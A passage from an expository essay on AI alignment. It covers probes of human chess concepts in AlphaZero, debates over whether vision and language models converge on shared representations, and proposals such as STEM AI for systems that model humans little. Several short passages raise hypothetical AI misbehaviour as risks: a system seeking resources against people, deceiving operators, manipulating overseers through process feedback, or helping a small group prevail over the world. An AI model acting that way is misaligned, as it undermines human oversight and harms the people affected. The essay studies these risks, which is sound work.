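The first term brings the estimate closer to the actual result, the second brings the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network then plays the next games. After nine hours and 44 million games of chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion program with an evaluation function that people designed by hand. AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest.

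According to Silver and colleagues, people still gave AlphaZero the rules, which it uses to simulate moves and score finished games, and a few facts about typical games, such as the usual number of legal moves. The rules also shaped the input, a stack of 8 × 8 grids with a separate grid for each player's pawns, knights, bishops and so on. Other grids record details such as whether a player may still castle. The network's design suits a board because it combines information from neighbouring squares first. People also supplied the goal of winning, through the scores for *z*.

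At least one of these choices hardly affected the strength of play. When Silver and colleagues replaced their structured encoding of moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower, but the final result was almost the same. They didn't check whether the network formed the same concepts.

### Reading concepts out of the network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts inside the network. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, "has both bishops" is 1 if the player has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise. They took many concepts from Stockfish's evaluation function, including king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), and wrote another 116 themselves, such as forks, pins and features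 of the pawn structure.

They tested for each concept with a **linear probe**. The main part of the network has 20 layers, each of which turns a position into 16,384 numbers called activations. If **z** is the list of activations at one layer, the probe predicts the concept's value as

**w** · **z** + *b*

which is a weighted sum plus a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts this sum into a probability. The researchers fitted **w** and *b* to as many as 100,000 positions, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero, and tested the result on 30,000 others. A weighted sum is too simple to work out much chess by itself, so a probe that succeeds suggests that the network has already done most of the work. As controls, the researchers also fitted probes to the raw input and tried to predict random numbers from the activations.

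For concepts with a range of values, they measured accuracy by *r*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. Probes for Stockfish's overall score of a position reached an *r*² above 0.75 in the middle of the network. Probes also predicted quite accurately whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Accuracy for checkmate threats increased from layer to layer, which suggests that the network works out some of the opponent's possible moves before the search begins. Other concepts, especially those about pawns, were hard to predict at every layer, possibly in part because of the penalty on the weights.

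The result for Stockfish's overall score is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it seems, because that score and AlphaZero's *v* both estimate who is winning. They would largely agree even if the two programs reached their estimates through entirely different concepts. A result for a specific concept, such as a checkmate threat, is better evidence of overlap.

Training lasted a million steps, and many concepts began to be readable around step 32,000. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict *v* from concepts alone to see which ones mattered to the network's evaluation. When they used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the best weights settled close to the values that beginners learn, with a rook worth about five pawns and a queen about nine. Piece values began to predict *v* at about 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility mattered only from about 32,000.

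Kramnik reached similar conclusions without seeing these results. He looked at random samples of games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from step 16,000 seemed to him to judge the value of pieces crudely, and the version from step 32,000 exploited this weakness. He thought the version from step 64,000 improved mainly in evaluating king safety.

### Five centuries of openings

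Human players and AlphaZero arrived at their opening moves in opposite ways. White has 20 possible first moves, and McGrath and colleagues used entropy, in bits, to measure how widely players spread their choices among them. Entropy is 0 if everyone plays the same move and log₂ 20, or 4.32, if all 20 are equally common. The last column of the table converts each entropy into the number of equally common moves that would produce it.

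| Player and period | Entropy of the first move | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top humans, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76–3.02 bits | 7–8 |

Early human players nearly always moved the king's pawn two squares, and later players gradually took up alternatives. AlphaZero started with every move equally likely and discarded the bad ones. Its final figures would probably be lower without the random variation that training adds to its games.

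Despite these different routes, AlphaZero found much of what people had found. Silver and colleagues report that during training it discovered the twelve most popular human openings and played each frequently. McGrath and colleagues found that it first learned roughly what pieces are worth, then took up the standard first moves over a short period.

Chance also affected which moves AlphaZero preferred. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black can reply with a pawn move or with a knight move called the Berlin defence. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik used it successfully at the highest level. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. Two networks gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. Opening theorists see no major difference in quality between the two replies,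 so strong play doesn't require either one. However, when the researchers repeated their probes on a second training run, human concepts emerged in much the same way.

### What a successful probe does not prove

The board position determines the value of every concept McGrath and colleagues tested, so the network's input already contains this information. The network can only make it easier to extract. Like Wentworth, McGrath and colleagues give encryption as an example of information that is present but hard to use. AlphaZero represents many chess concepts clearly enough that a weighted sum of its activations can recover them.

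A probe also can't show that the network uses the concept the probe detects. The probe may be responding to something else that usually accompanies the concept, and testing it on new positions won't reveal this if the two nearly always occur together. To check whether the network uses the concept, researchers could alter the relevant activations and see whether AlphaZero plays differently. McGrath and colleagues discuss this test but warn that it might put the network in a state that never occurs in normal play, which would make the results hard to interpret.

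There is no level of accuracy at which a concept becomes definitely present, and a probe's failures can be as informative as its successes. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's overall score. In all twelve where the probe was more favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. The discrepancy came from a difference in how the two programs divide the work between evaluation and search. Stockfish can leave such captures out of its evaluation because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

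### Concepts that human play lacks

Probes for human concepts can find only what people have already thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released as a preprint in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts without using human labels.

They started from AlphaZero's own search. In a given position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights **v** such that

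**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

where **z**⁺ contains the activations at some point in the preferred line and **z**⁻ the activations at the same point in a rejected one. The same weights had to work along the whole line and for several rejected alternatives. Among the candidates, the method favours weights that are mostly zero. The result represents something that increases when AlphaZero follows its plan, although nobody has specified what it is. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

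Most such lists would be of little interest, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They tested whether a concept was teachable by showing another AI positions that illustrated it and checking whether the AI improved at similar positions. They tested whether it was new by comparing the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, and kept only concepts containing information unique to the first set. They had reason to expect some new concepts because, in two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than those from human games, even though the raw positions varied in fewer.

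In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Schut and colleagues then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, on positions that illustrated the new concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions than before. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and small. Ordinary practice with this sort of puzzle may account for some of the improvement.

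The study is good evidence that AlphaZero has concepts that don't appear in human games, but weaker evidence that those concepts are alien. According to Schut and colleagues, many of them combine familiar ideas in ways that break traditional principles. They suspect that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain positions and overlook them elsewhere, whereas AlphaZero formed its own associations. The selection process also favours concepts close to human ones, because it excludes any concept that the network doesn't represent as a weighted sum or that no other system could learn from examples. The experiment therefore can't show how much of AlphaZero's play depends on concepts that people couldn't learn.

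### Why the concepts overlap

The rules of chess probably force some concepts on any strong player. From the middle of an empty board, a queen can move to 27 squares and a knight to only eight. A player that didn't value queens above knights would keep making bad exchanges, whatever its brain or hardware. If AlphaZero's concepts overlap with ours for this reason, the overlap supports the natural abstraction hypothesis.

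The human-made encoding could also explain why probes find human concepts in AlphaZero. Each type of piece has its own grid, so a probe can read the number of pieces directly from the input. McGrath and colleagues could read it at every layer and every stage of training, so finding this concept inside AlphaZero reveals nothing about what it learned. But the encoding can't explain most of the other results. For example, the same probes could barely read Stockfish's overall score from the untrained network, which had the same encoding and design. The difference came from training, which used no human games.

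The encoding and the design could still have influenced which concepts AlphaZero learned, if several sets of concepts would have worked equally well. The agreement between training runs doesn't rule this out, because both runs used the same encoding and design. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well, so the knowledge depends on the game. But it also suggests that the design must contribute something general, since one design learned all three games.

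The choice of probes limits the evidence further. McGrath and colleagues asked how many human concepts they could find in AlphaZero, not what share of its concepts are human. A network that used a hundred human concepts and ten thousand others could pass the same tests as one that used only the hundred. The test positions also came from human games, so a concept that matters mainly in positions people never reach was unlikely to show up. In the 2022 journal version, an analysis that didn't start from a list of concepts produced some patterns that people could interpret. This helps a little, though people still decided what the patterns meant.

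Chess may also be unusually well suited to human-like concepts. People invented it and changed its rules over centuries, presumably keeping versions that rewarded the kind of thinking they could do and enjoyed. If so, human-like concepts would help even a player that had never met a human.

A pattern that helps a program play chess well doesn't necessarily follow from the rules. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a 270-million-parameter network that plays without searching ahead. It reaches grandmaster strength in ordinary chess but falls to nearly amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. The pieces move the same way in both games, so concepts that depended only on how they move should have carried over better. Unlike AlphaZero, the network didn't learn by self-play, so its failure doesn't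 show that AlphaZero would fail too. But according to the paper, Schut and colleagues looked only at standard chess positions, so it's unknown how well AlphaZero's new concepts would carry over to Chess960.

Researchers could separate these explanations more directly by changing one human contribution at a time. They could scramble the squares in the input and use a network with no built-in information about which squares are neighbours. If king safety still emerged, the encoding could hardly be responsible. They could also test whether the concepts change with the rules by probing the AlphaZero networks already trained on several variants that Kramnik proposed. To test whether chess is a special case, they would need games that no human had designed for other humans, perhaps with rules generated at random.

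For now, the game itself seems the best explanation for why AlphaZero learned simple concepts such as piece values and checkmate threats, which are obviously connected to winning. The case is weaker for concepts like king safety. Stockfish's formula for king safety is only one of many a programmer might have written, and a partial match with it could have several explanations.

### What remains human in AlphaZero

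AlphaZero didn't have to work out which physical details to ignore, the problem that made impact measures so difficult. The physical state of a wooden chess set includes the exact position of each piece within its square and any dust on the board. The rules of chess leave these details out, so AlphaZero started with a board already coarse-grained into 64 squares and a few types of piece. Its concepts therefore show what a learner can build on a description that people have provided, but not that a learner would arrive at such a description from molecules or camera images. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has the same gap, since its two observers agree in advance on what the parts of the world are.

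This description reflects human senses and scale, since people need to tell the pieces apart and move them by hand. Human interests also shaped the rules. For example, a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, because people don't want to play forever. AlphaZero's input includes a counter for this rule.

AlphaZero has almost no information about people. A few rules and a counter would not help it flatter an inspector or deceive an operator, so it avoids nearly all the hazards that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. It is less clear that it avoids the last one, the emergence of unexpected agents in a system that predicts agents. AlphaZero has to anticipate an opponent that is trying to win, and the checkmate probes suggest that its network represents what such an opponent could do. Because it learned by playing against a copy of itself, its model of an opponent is not a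 model of a human.

AlphaZero could learn without human data because the rules of chess fully define success. No comparable rules define a good transit system, so it is much harder to build general systems this way.

Because AlphaZero was trained without human judgement, a grandmaster's opinion of its moves is also the kind of independent evidence that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted for audits. But an inspector who relied on approval alone might well have rejected the queen's retreat, which was the best move even though most players wouldn't have considered it.

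## Representations in models trained on human data

AlphaZero learned without human games, but it started from a board that people had already divided into squares and pieces. A vision model starts from pixels and has to find the objects itself, so it is a better test of whether a learner will divide an ordinary room into the same objects that people do. However, people took the photographs it learns from, and people wrote the text that language models learn from. If these networks end up with human categories, the categories may come from the world or only from how people photograph and write about it.

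### Comparing two networks

For each picture or sentence, a network computes a long list of numbers, which researchers call its **representation** of that input. Researchers compare two networks by checking whether inputs with similar lists in one network also have similar lists in the other. Comparing the lists number by number wouldn't work, because they may differ in length and the fifth number in one need not correspond to the fifth in the other.

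A common measure is the **mutual nearest-neighbour score**. For each item *i*, let *A*(*i*) be the set of the *k* items closest to it in the first network, and *B*(*i*) the set of the *k* closest in the second. The score is the average over all items of

|*A*(*i*) ∩ *B*(*i*)| / *k*

which is 1 if the two networks always give the same neighbours. With *n* items, unrelated networks score about *k*/(*n* − 1).

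Suppose we have photographs of a dog, a wolf, a cat, a bus, a lorry and a car, each with a caption. A vision model processes the photographs and a language model processes the captions. Both models place the animals near one another, the vehicles near one another, and the two groups far apart. With *k* = 2, each item's nearest neighbours in both models are the other two members of its group, so the score is a perfect 1.

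With *k* = 1, the models differ. The photograph of the dog is closest to that of the wolf, which looks like it, while its caption is closest to that of the cat, the other pet. The photograph of the bus is closest to that of the lorry, while its caption is closest to that of the car, which also carries passengers. If the models agree about the other four items, the score is 4/6. Whether the same two models agree perfectly or only partly therefore depends on how fine a distinction the measure requires.

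Another measure, **centred kernel alignment** (CKA), also runs from 0 to 1, but it compares the similarities among all the items instead of looking only at each item's closest neighbours.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) began the current debate by proposing that networks with different designs, training objectives and data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough network recovers the things that cast them. The hypothesis resembles Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns networks that researchers can already measure.

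Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models, using photographs of places. Models that did well on many standard visual tasks had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more. They also compared vision models with language models trained only on text, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The scores were still low. The highest was 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance for 1,024 pairs and *k* = 10.

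Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell events that occur close together in time from events that don't. The best similarity it can assign to events *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

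log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) · P(*b*))]

If a vase is present 10% of the time, flowers are present 10% of the time, and both are present 5% of the time, their pointwise mutual information is log(0.05/(0.1 × 0.1)), or log 5. A network trained on pictures and one trained on words learn the same similarities if each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description.

Huh and colleagues tested this idea on real data about colours. Language models arrange colour words roughly as people perceive the colours, and an arrangement based on which colours occur together in a set of small photographs is roughly the same. The experiment shows that two records of human vision agree, since people who see in colour wrote the text and the photographs came from cameras made for human eyes.

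Huh and colleagues acknowledge that pictures and descriptions don't correspond one to one. For example, a sentence can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and a picture can't easily express a belief in free speech. They also note that systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge, and that AI researchers often try to imitate human thinking, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They leave open whether an alignment score of 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with most of the differences unexplained.

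### Calibration and larger samples

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two biases. First, the similarity measure CKA is well above zero even for unrelated networks when representations contain many numbers and the sample is small, and larger networks usually have longer representations. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives 144 chances of a lucky match for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

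To correct for both biases, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, repeat the whole comparison many times, and find the score τ that shuffled data rarely exceeds. The calibrated score is then

max((*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

where *s* is the original score. If *s* is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the calibrated score is only 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the nearest-neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks' representations increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are or in the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, and regard it as a refinement of the original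 claim.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a sample of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. They kept the same 1,024 test items but looked for neighbours in much larger collections.

| Size of collection | Score with *k* = 10 | Score with *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

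The lower scores are still far above chance, but identical representations would agree in a collection of any size. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure can still detect similarity at that size. When Koepke and colleagues kept *k* at 1% of the items as the collection grew, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. As with the dog and the bus, the models agree on broad groups but differ within them. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model may find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

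On a standard set of labelled photographs, more detailed captions improved agreement between vision and language models only until the captions reached 100 to 250 words. Agreement at that point, measured by the ordering of all the distances between items, was only 51 to 58% of the agreement between two vision models. Agreement has also grown more slowly as models have become more capable. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the trend partly continues on tests closer to plain text prediction.

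The remaining agreement may not come from a shared picture of reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 after training, and attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. The exact figures may mean little, since CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found easy to inflate, but the result shows why comparisons need untrained networks as a control. *Representation biases* (2025) suggests that the similarity between networks may come mainly from whichever features are easiest to learn, even if those features matter little to what the networks compute.

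Theorists have since narrowed the claim further. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the kinds of agreement that two networks reliably reach depend on their training procedure and objective. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues against inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations.

The evidence now supports a modest version of the hypothesis, that capable vision and language models share broad categories and roughly agree on which things are alike. That would probably be enough to tell a vase from a car. But an impact measure also has to distinguish a whole vase from a cracked one, and disregard a slight turn of the vase. Agreement between pictures and text is weakest for fine distinctions like these.

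### Human categories and language models' categories

Two networks could agree with each other but not with people, so researchers also need to compare networks with people directly. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with people, using three psychology studies from the 1970s. In those studies, people judged how well 1,049 items, such as a chair or a robin, fitted 34 categories, such as furniture or birds.

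Shani and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort each model's representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured how well the clusters matched the categories on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored about 0.55 at their best layers. Size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times larger.

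The models matched human judgments less closely within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues tested whether "robin" was also closer to "bird" in the models' representations. For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. This test is rather crude, since a model might represent typicality by something other than the distance between two words. It also required access to the models' internal representations, which excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

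The third comparison concerns the trade-off between compression and meaning. A few large categories are easy to store but blur differences, while many small ones preserve the differences at a greater cost. Shani and colleagues score a set of categories by

*I*(*X*; *C*) + β · *D*

where lower is better. *I*(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is, *D* is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category, and β sets the balance. If eight items form two categories of four, the first term is log₂ 8 − log₂ 4, or 1 bit. If each item has its own category, the first term rises to 3 bits and *D* falls to zero.

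By this measure, the models' clusters were always more efficient than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories because these support flexible reasoning. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the distances in *D* are between a model's representations, and k-means chooses clusters to keep these distances small. Human categories weren't chosen this way, so they would probably have scored worse even if the models represented concepts the way people do.

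Human categories also vary widely. Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025) describes a study by Nava Haghighi and colleagues, who put 14 questions to four earlier-generation chatbots. Every chatbot defined humans as biological individuals, and one described them as interconnected beings only when the team asked about non-Western philosophies. Haghighi also asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree and got one without roots. When she said she was from Iran, it produced a tree in a desert with stereotypical Iranian patterns, still without roots. Roots appeared only when she added that everything in the world is connected. An ontology learned from human data can therefore favour some people's distinctions over others', even when the data contains both.

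### The world or the data

Human senses and scale shape what photographs and sound recordings contain, before any network starts to learn from them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) notes that an ordinary photograph records only light between about 380 and 780 nanometres, the range that human eyes detect, and usually from the height of a person's eyes. Sound recordings are likewise limited to the range of human hearing.

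Photographers also select by interest, putting the vase in the middle of the frame and leaving out the dust behind the door. Many vision models now train without human labels, but their training pictures still reflect this selection. *Position* (2026), a paper on human influence in unlabelled data, notes that web searches for "tiger" and "cup" return pictures with strong regularities that any network trained on them will inherit. It also reports that one family of label-free models improved on a standard recognition test when given more pictures centred on single objects, but got worse when given more generic pictures. The framing seems to provide some of the information that labels used to provide.

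This makes agreement between such models hard to interpret. Networks trained on human photographs and text should agree just as much about vases, doors and dogs whether the world itself has these divisions or only the photographs and text do, so their agreement can't favour either explanation. Adding more models trained on the same kind of data doesn't help.

*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) finds that as vision models perform better, they become more similar to one another and to activity in the human visual cortex. The similarity to the cortex may come from similar input, since the cortex also learned from scenes at human eye level, in visible light.

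To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change only the training data. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained three copies of one vision model from scratch, each on ten million unlabeled images. One copy learned from ordinary pictures, including Instagram posts and street views, another from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells. They then showed all three models ordinary photographs that volunteers had viewed in brain scanners and tested how well a weighted sum of each model's activations predicted the volunteers' brain activity.

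Training made all three models more brain-like, including the two trained without everyday scenes. Raugel and colleagues think these two learned simple visual statistics that many environments share, which would explain their partial match with the brain's early visual areas. But the model trained on ordinary pictures matched the brain significantly better, both in the first visual area, which responds to simple features, and in a region of the prefrontal cortex.

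Both explanations are therefore partly right, at least for this kind of model, because only some of the similarity between networks and people depends on photographers. The experiment can't show exactly how much, because the test photographs were of ordinary scenes, which put the satellite and cell models at a disadvantage. Brain activity is also an indirect measure of categories. Raugel and colleagues didn't test whether the satellite model grouped vases with other vases, or whether the three models agreed with one another.

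### Galaxies and molecules

Astronomical data has less human framing, since people didn't arrange the galaxies and many telescopes detect light that people can't see. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) compared eleven families of models on visible and infrared images of the same galaxies. They also used spectra, which look nothing like pictures and record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength.

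They first tested whether the models recover variables that physicists use. They used linear probes, as McGrath and colleagues had with AlphaZero, to look for each galaxy's mass, its rate of star formation relative to its mass, and its redshift, which indicates its distance. Larger models generally did better, although only one of the image models had been trained mainly on galaxies. That model fitted the same trends as the rest, which suggests that training on everyday pictures had not made the others represent galaxies very differently.

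Borrell and colleagues then compared neighbours, the galaxies that a model represents as similar. Models that recovered more physics agreed more with other models about neighbours, whereas agreement in overall layout, measured by CKA, mostly showed no such trend. The researchers also compared image models with a model of spectra that, they report, was never trained on images. The better an image model recovered the physical variables, the more its neighbours matched those of the spectra model. Pairs of image models agreed less when the researchers removed the directions that encoded the three variables, but not when they removed random directions.

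This is the best evidence so far that some of the agreement between models comes from the world, but it is incomplete. Most of the models had first learned from ordinary photographs, and Borrell and colleagues converted the telescope images into three-colour pictures to suit them. They also left the DINOv3 model family out of most of the neighbour comparisons because it had shown the opposite trend. Its larger versions were more like the model that had trained them and less like the other models. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026), a layer-by-layer study of the same data, warns in its title against treating matching layouts as matching physics.

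*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models of molecules, materials and proteins also develop more similar representations as they improve. Chemists had already divided matter into molecules and proteins before the models were trained, much as people had divided AlphaZero's board into squares, so human choices shaped this data even though no photographer did.

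Training a network to predict how a scene will change might make it more likely to learn physical variables than training it to classify still images. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) trained several networks to make such predictions, each starting from a different vision model. Many of them grouped situations in similar ways, and parts of one good predictor could sometimes replace parts of another. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that the networks recovered physical laws.

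A cleaner test would use cameras that nobody aims. Researchers could place them in houses at random heights and angles, set them to record at random times, and add sensors for infrared light or echoes. They would train one network from scratch on these recordings and an identical network on photographs that people took in the same houses. Then they would record new scenes in both ways at once and compare the networks' nearest neighbours, using untrained networks as a control. The collection of scenes would have to be large enough to test fine distinctions. If both networks placed a whole vase closer to other whole vases than to a broken one, photographers' choices could not explain that grouping.

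Even then, the houses would be full of things that people made, so the test would remove the influence of whoever took the photographs but not of the people who made the objects in them. Galaxies avoid this problem, but findings about them may not apply to the objects a household robot could break.

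## Systems built or trained to know little about humans

A designer who wants a system to know little about humans could confine it to subjects in which people hardly appear, such as chemistry or number theory. In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described such a system and called it STEM AI, after the abbreviation for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

### Three ways to keep people out

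STEM AI would learn only from abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would also use transparency tools to read the network's internal activity and check that it never reasons about anything else. Hubinger's motive came from Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation.

Hubinger did not expect a STEM AI to have good goals. If it became as good as possible at its problems, it would probably still have an incentive to acquire resources, which would put it in conflict with people. He hoped it would never reason far enough outside its subject to act on that incentive. But a system that reasons only about engineering could still design another AI without that limit, so Hubinger wanted a further safeguard. Developers might prevent the system from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or limit any such search to looking a short way ahead.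 He thought this might be easier without human models, because a system that models agents may be more likely to become an agent itself.

Another option is to train a system in **procedurally generated worlds**. A program randomly generates each world's layout, objects and sometimes its laws, and sets goals for the system to reach. No person designs any individual world, and the program can make as many as training requires.

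Developers could also let a system learn about many things but restrict what it thinks about, as the defender in the exchange over implicit ontologies suggested. One participant in that discussion said developers would need an easy way to permit or forbid a topic, a way to verify whether the system was thinking about it, and in particular a way to forbid thinking about people. Another observed that anyone with such fine control would have few safety problems left, since they could forbid whatever was dangerous. That makes the ability valuable, but also suggests it will be very hard to get.

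The table shows where people enter each design.

| Part of the design | STEM AI | Generated worlds | Restricted subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Human concepts, though raw measurements could replace some | Whatever the programmer builds in | Human concepts |
| Data | Experiments and calculations, or textbooks | Made by a program | Mostly human text |
| Task | People choose it | Can be random | People choose it |
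| Success test | Calculation or experiment, for some problems | The program computes it | Often human judgement |
| Use of the output | People choose it | People must find a real problem that it fits | People choose it |

Training data is the easiest part of a system to free from information about people. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, learned from shapes that biologists had measured. Biologists chose which proteins to measure, so the data reflects human interests, but a list of protein structures would hardly help a system deceive anyone. A chemistry textbook contains more information about people, because it also shows what its author expected readers to find difficult.

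How success is judged depends on the question. An experiment can settle whether a predicted protein shape is right, but whether a drug based on that protein is worth its side effects depends on what patients will tolerate.

Training in generated worlds goes furthest in removing people, but it is less useful because most random tasks teach nothing that anyone needs. A designer who adjusts the generator until its worlds teach useful skills is again selecting by human interests, as with Kumar and Garrabrant's tuned puzzles.

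None of the designs removes models of humans from the last part, the use of the output, and it is hard to see why one would want to. Hubinger thought that STEM AI could bring enormous benefits through medicine or nanotechnology. But it could not help people align later systems, because that requires thinking about humans. It might even leave the world worse off, by making advanced AI easier to build without showing how to make it safer. He suggested using it to develop technologies that might help, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), though he was unsure whether this was possible or would help.

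### How much a useful system has to be told

Shah thinks any such system will be limited, because only a very small fraction of possible behaviours are useful. In his comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's post, he imagines the space of everything an AI could do, or of every goal it could have. Each bit of information about what people want halves this space.

Suppose a household robot has to put 20 objects away on eight shelves. There are 8^20 = 2^60 possible arrangements, so the robot needs 60 bits of information to identify the one its owner wants. An impact measure supplies a few of these bits, since people usually prefer plans that change little, but it doesn't determine where the cups go. A robot with all 60 bits has a lot of information about its owner's habits, whether or not anyone built a human model into it. To illustrate the difference in usefulness, Shah compared Siri, which he took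 to run mostly on hand-written rules, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

Shah adds that the system must weight each bit of information correctly. He worries that an AI with a strong impact measure would let a mild preference for small effects override all other considerations, and so do nothing. He prefers to infer what people want from the state of a room, because this provides more information and the system treats it as evidence.

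The argument is convincing for the shelves but weaker in general, because information that picks out a behaviour need not be about people. Specifying a 10,000-character mathematical proof takes about 66,000 bits if there are 95 printable characters to choose from. The statement to be proved might be only 200 characters long, or at most about 1,300 bits, and a computer can find the proof by searching. AlphaZero's chess moves are also highly specific, although the rules of chess fit on a few pages. Hardly any of the information in either example would help to predict a person.

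Shah made a possible exception for tools with exact formal specifications, though he expected an upper limit on their usefulness. His argument therefore applies mainly to goals that nobody can state briefly and exactly. But a brief goal usually omits what people take for granted. For example, a system told only to find a proof has no reason to leave other people's computers alone while it looks for one.

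Shah also objected that even if someone could build a capable system without human models, somebody else would build a more useful one with them. He saw two ways to prevent this. Governments and companies might coordinate very strongly, or one developer might get far ahead and use its AI to stop everyone else. In the second case, the AI would have to help a small group prevail over the rest of the world without being able to consider how society would react. It could contribute new technology, but people would have to devise the plan.

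### What oversight teaches a system

Garrabrant was more tentative in the 2021 conversation than these objections suggest. He thought it plausible that a very capable system could work on physics without modelling people, that such a system would be easier to make safe, and that it could do enough to get the world out of danger. He did not call any of this likely, but he thought the combination was probable enough to deserve much more attention than it was getting. Shah was a little more pessimistic about each part.

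Shah began by arguing that a system's task mainly determines how much it models people, and that the source of its training feedback matters much less. On this view, a physics system trained with human help would still mostly model physics. Garrabrant replied that oversight brings in information about humans even if the task doesn't.

How much a system can learn about its overseers from their scores depends on what they judge. If they score only results, such as whether a predicted orbit matches the observed one, the scores need not contain much information about the overseers. If they also judge how the system reached its answer, the scores depend on what the overseers notice, understand and find convincing, and the system can learn these things from the scores. An example is **debate**, a proposed training method in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Shah agreed that without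 any judgement of the process, debate would just be a two-player game, as in AlphaZero's training.

Shah said he had not appreciated this point before. He guessed that feedback on the process might multiply the amount of human information by ten for a physics system, though he admitted making up that number. For sales or marketing, he guessed an increase of about 1%, because such a system has to learn about people anyway.

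This is a problem for the developers of a human-free system, because judging how a system thinks is one of the main ways to find out whether it is safe. Garrabrant accepted that leaving out such judgments has a drawback, since a system that doesn't learn from people how to reason has to discover this for itself, by something like evolution, and may end up reasoning in ways that people can't follow. He thought this risk and the risk of manipulation were too different to compare directly, and wanted researchers to work on both.

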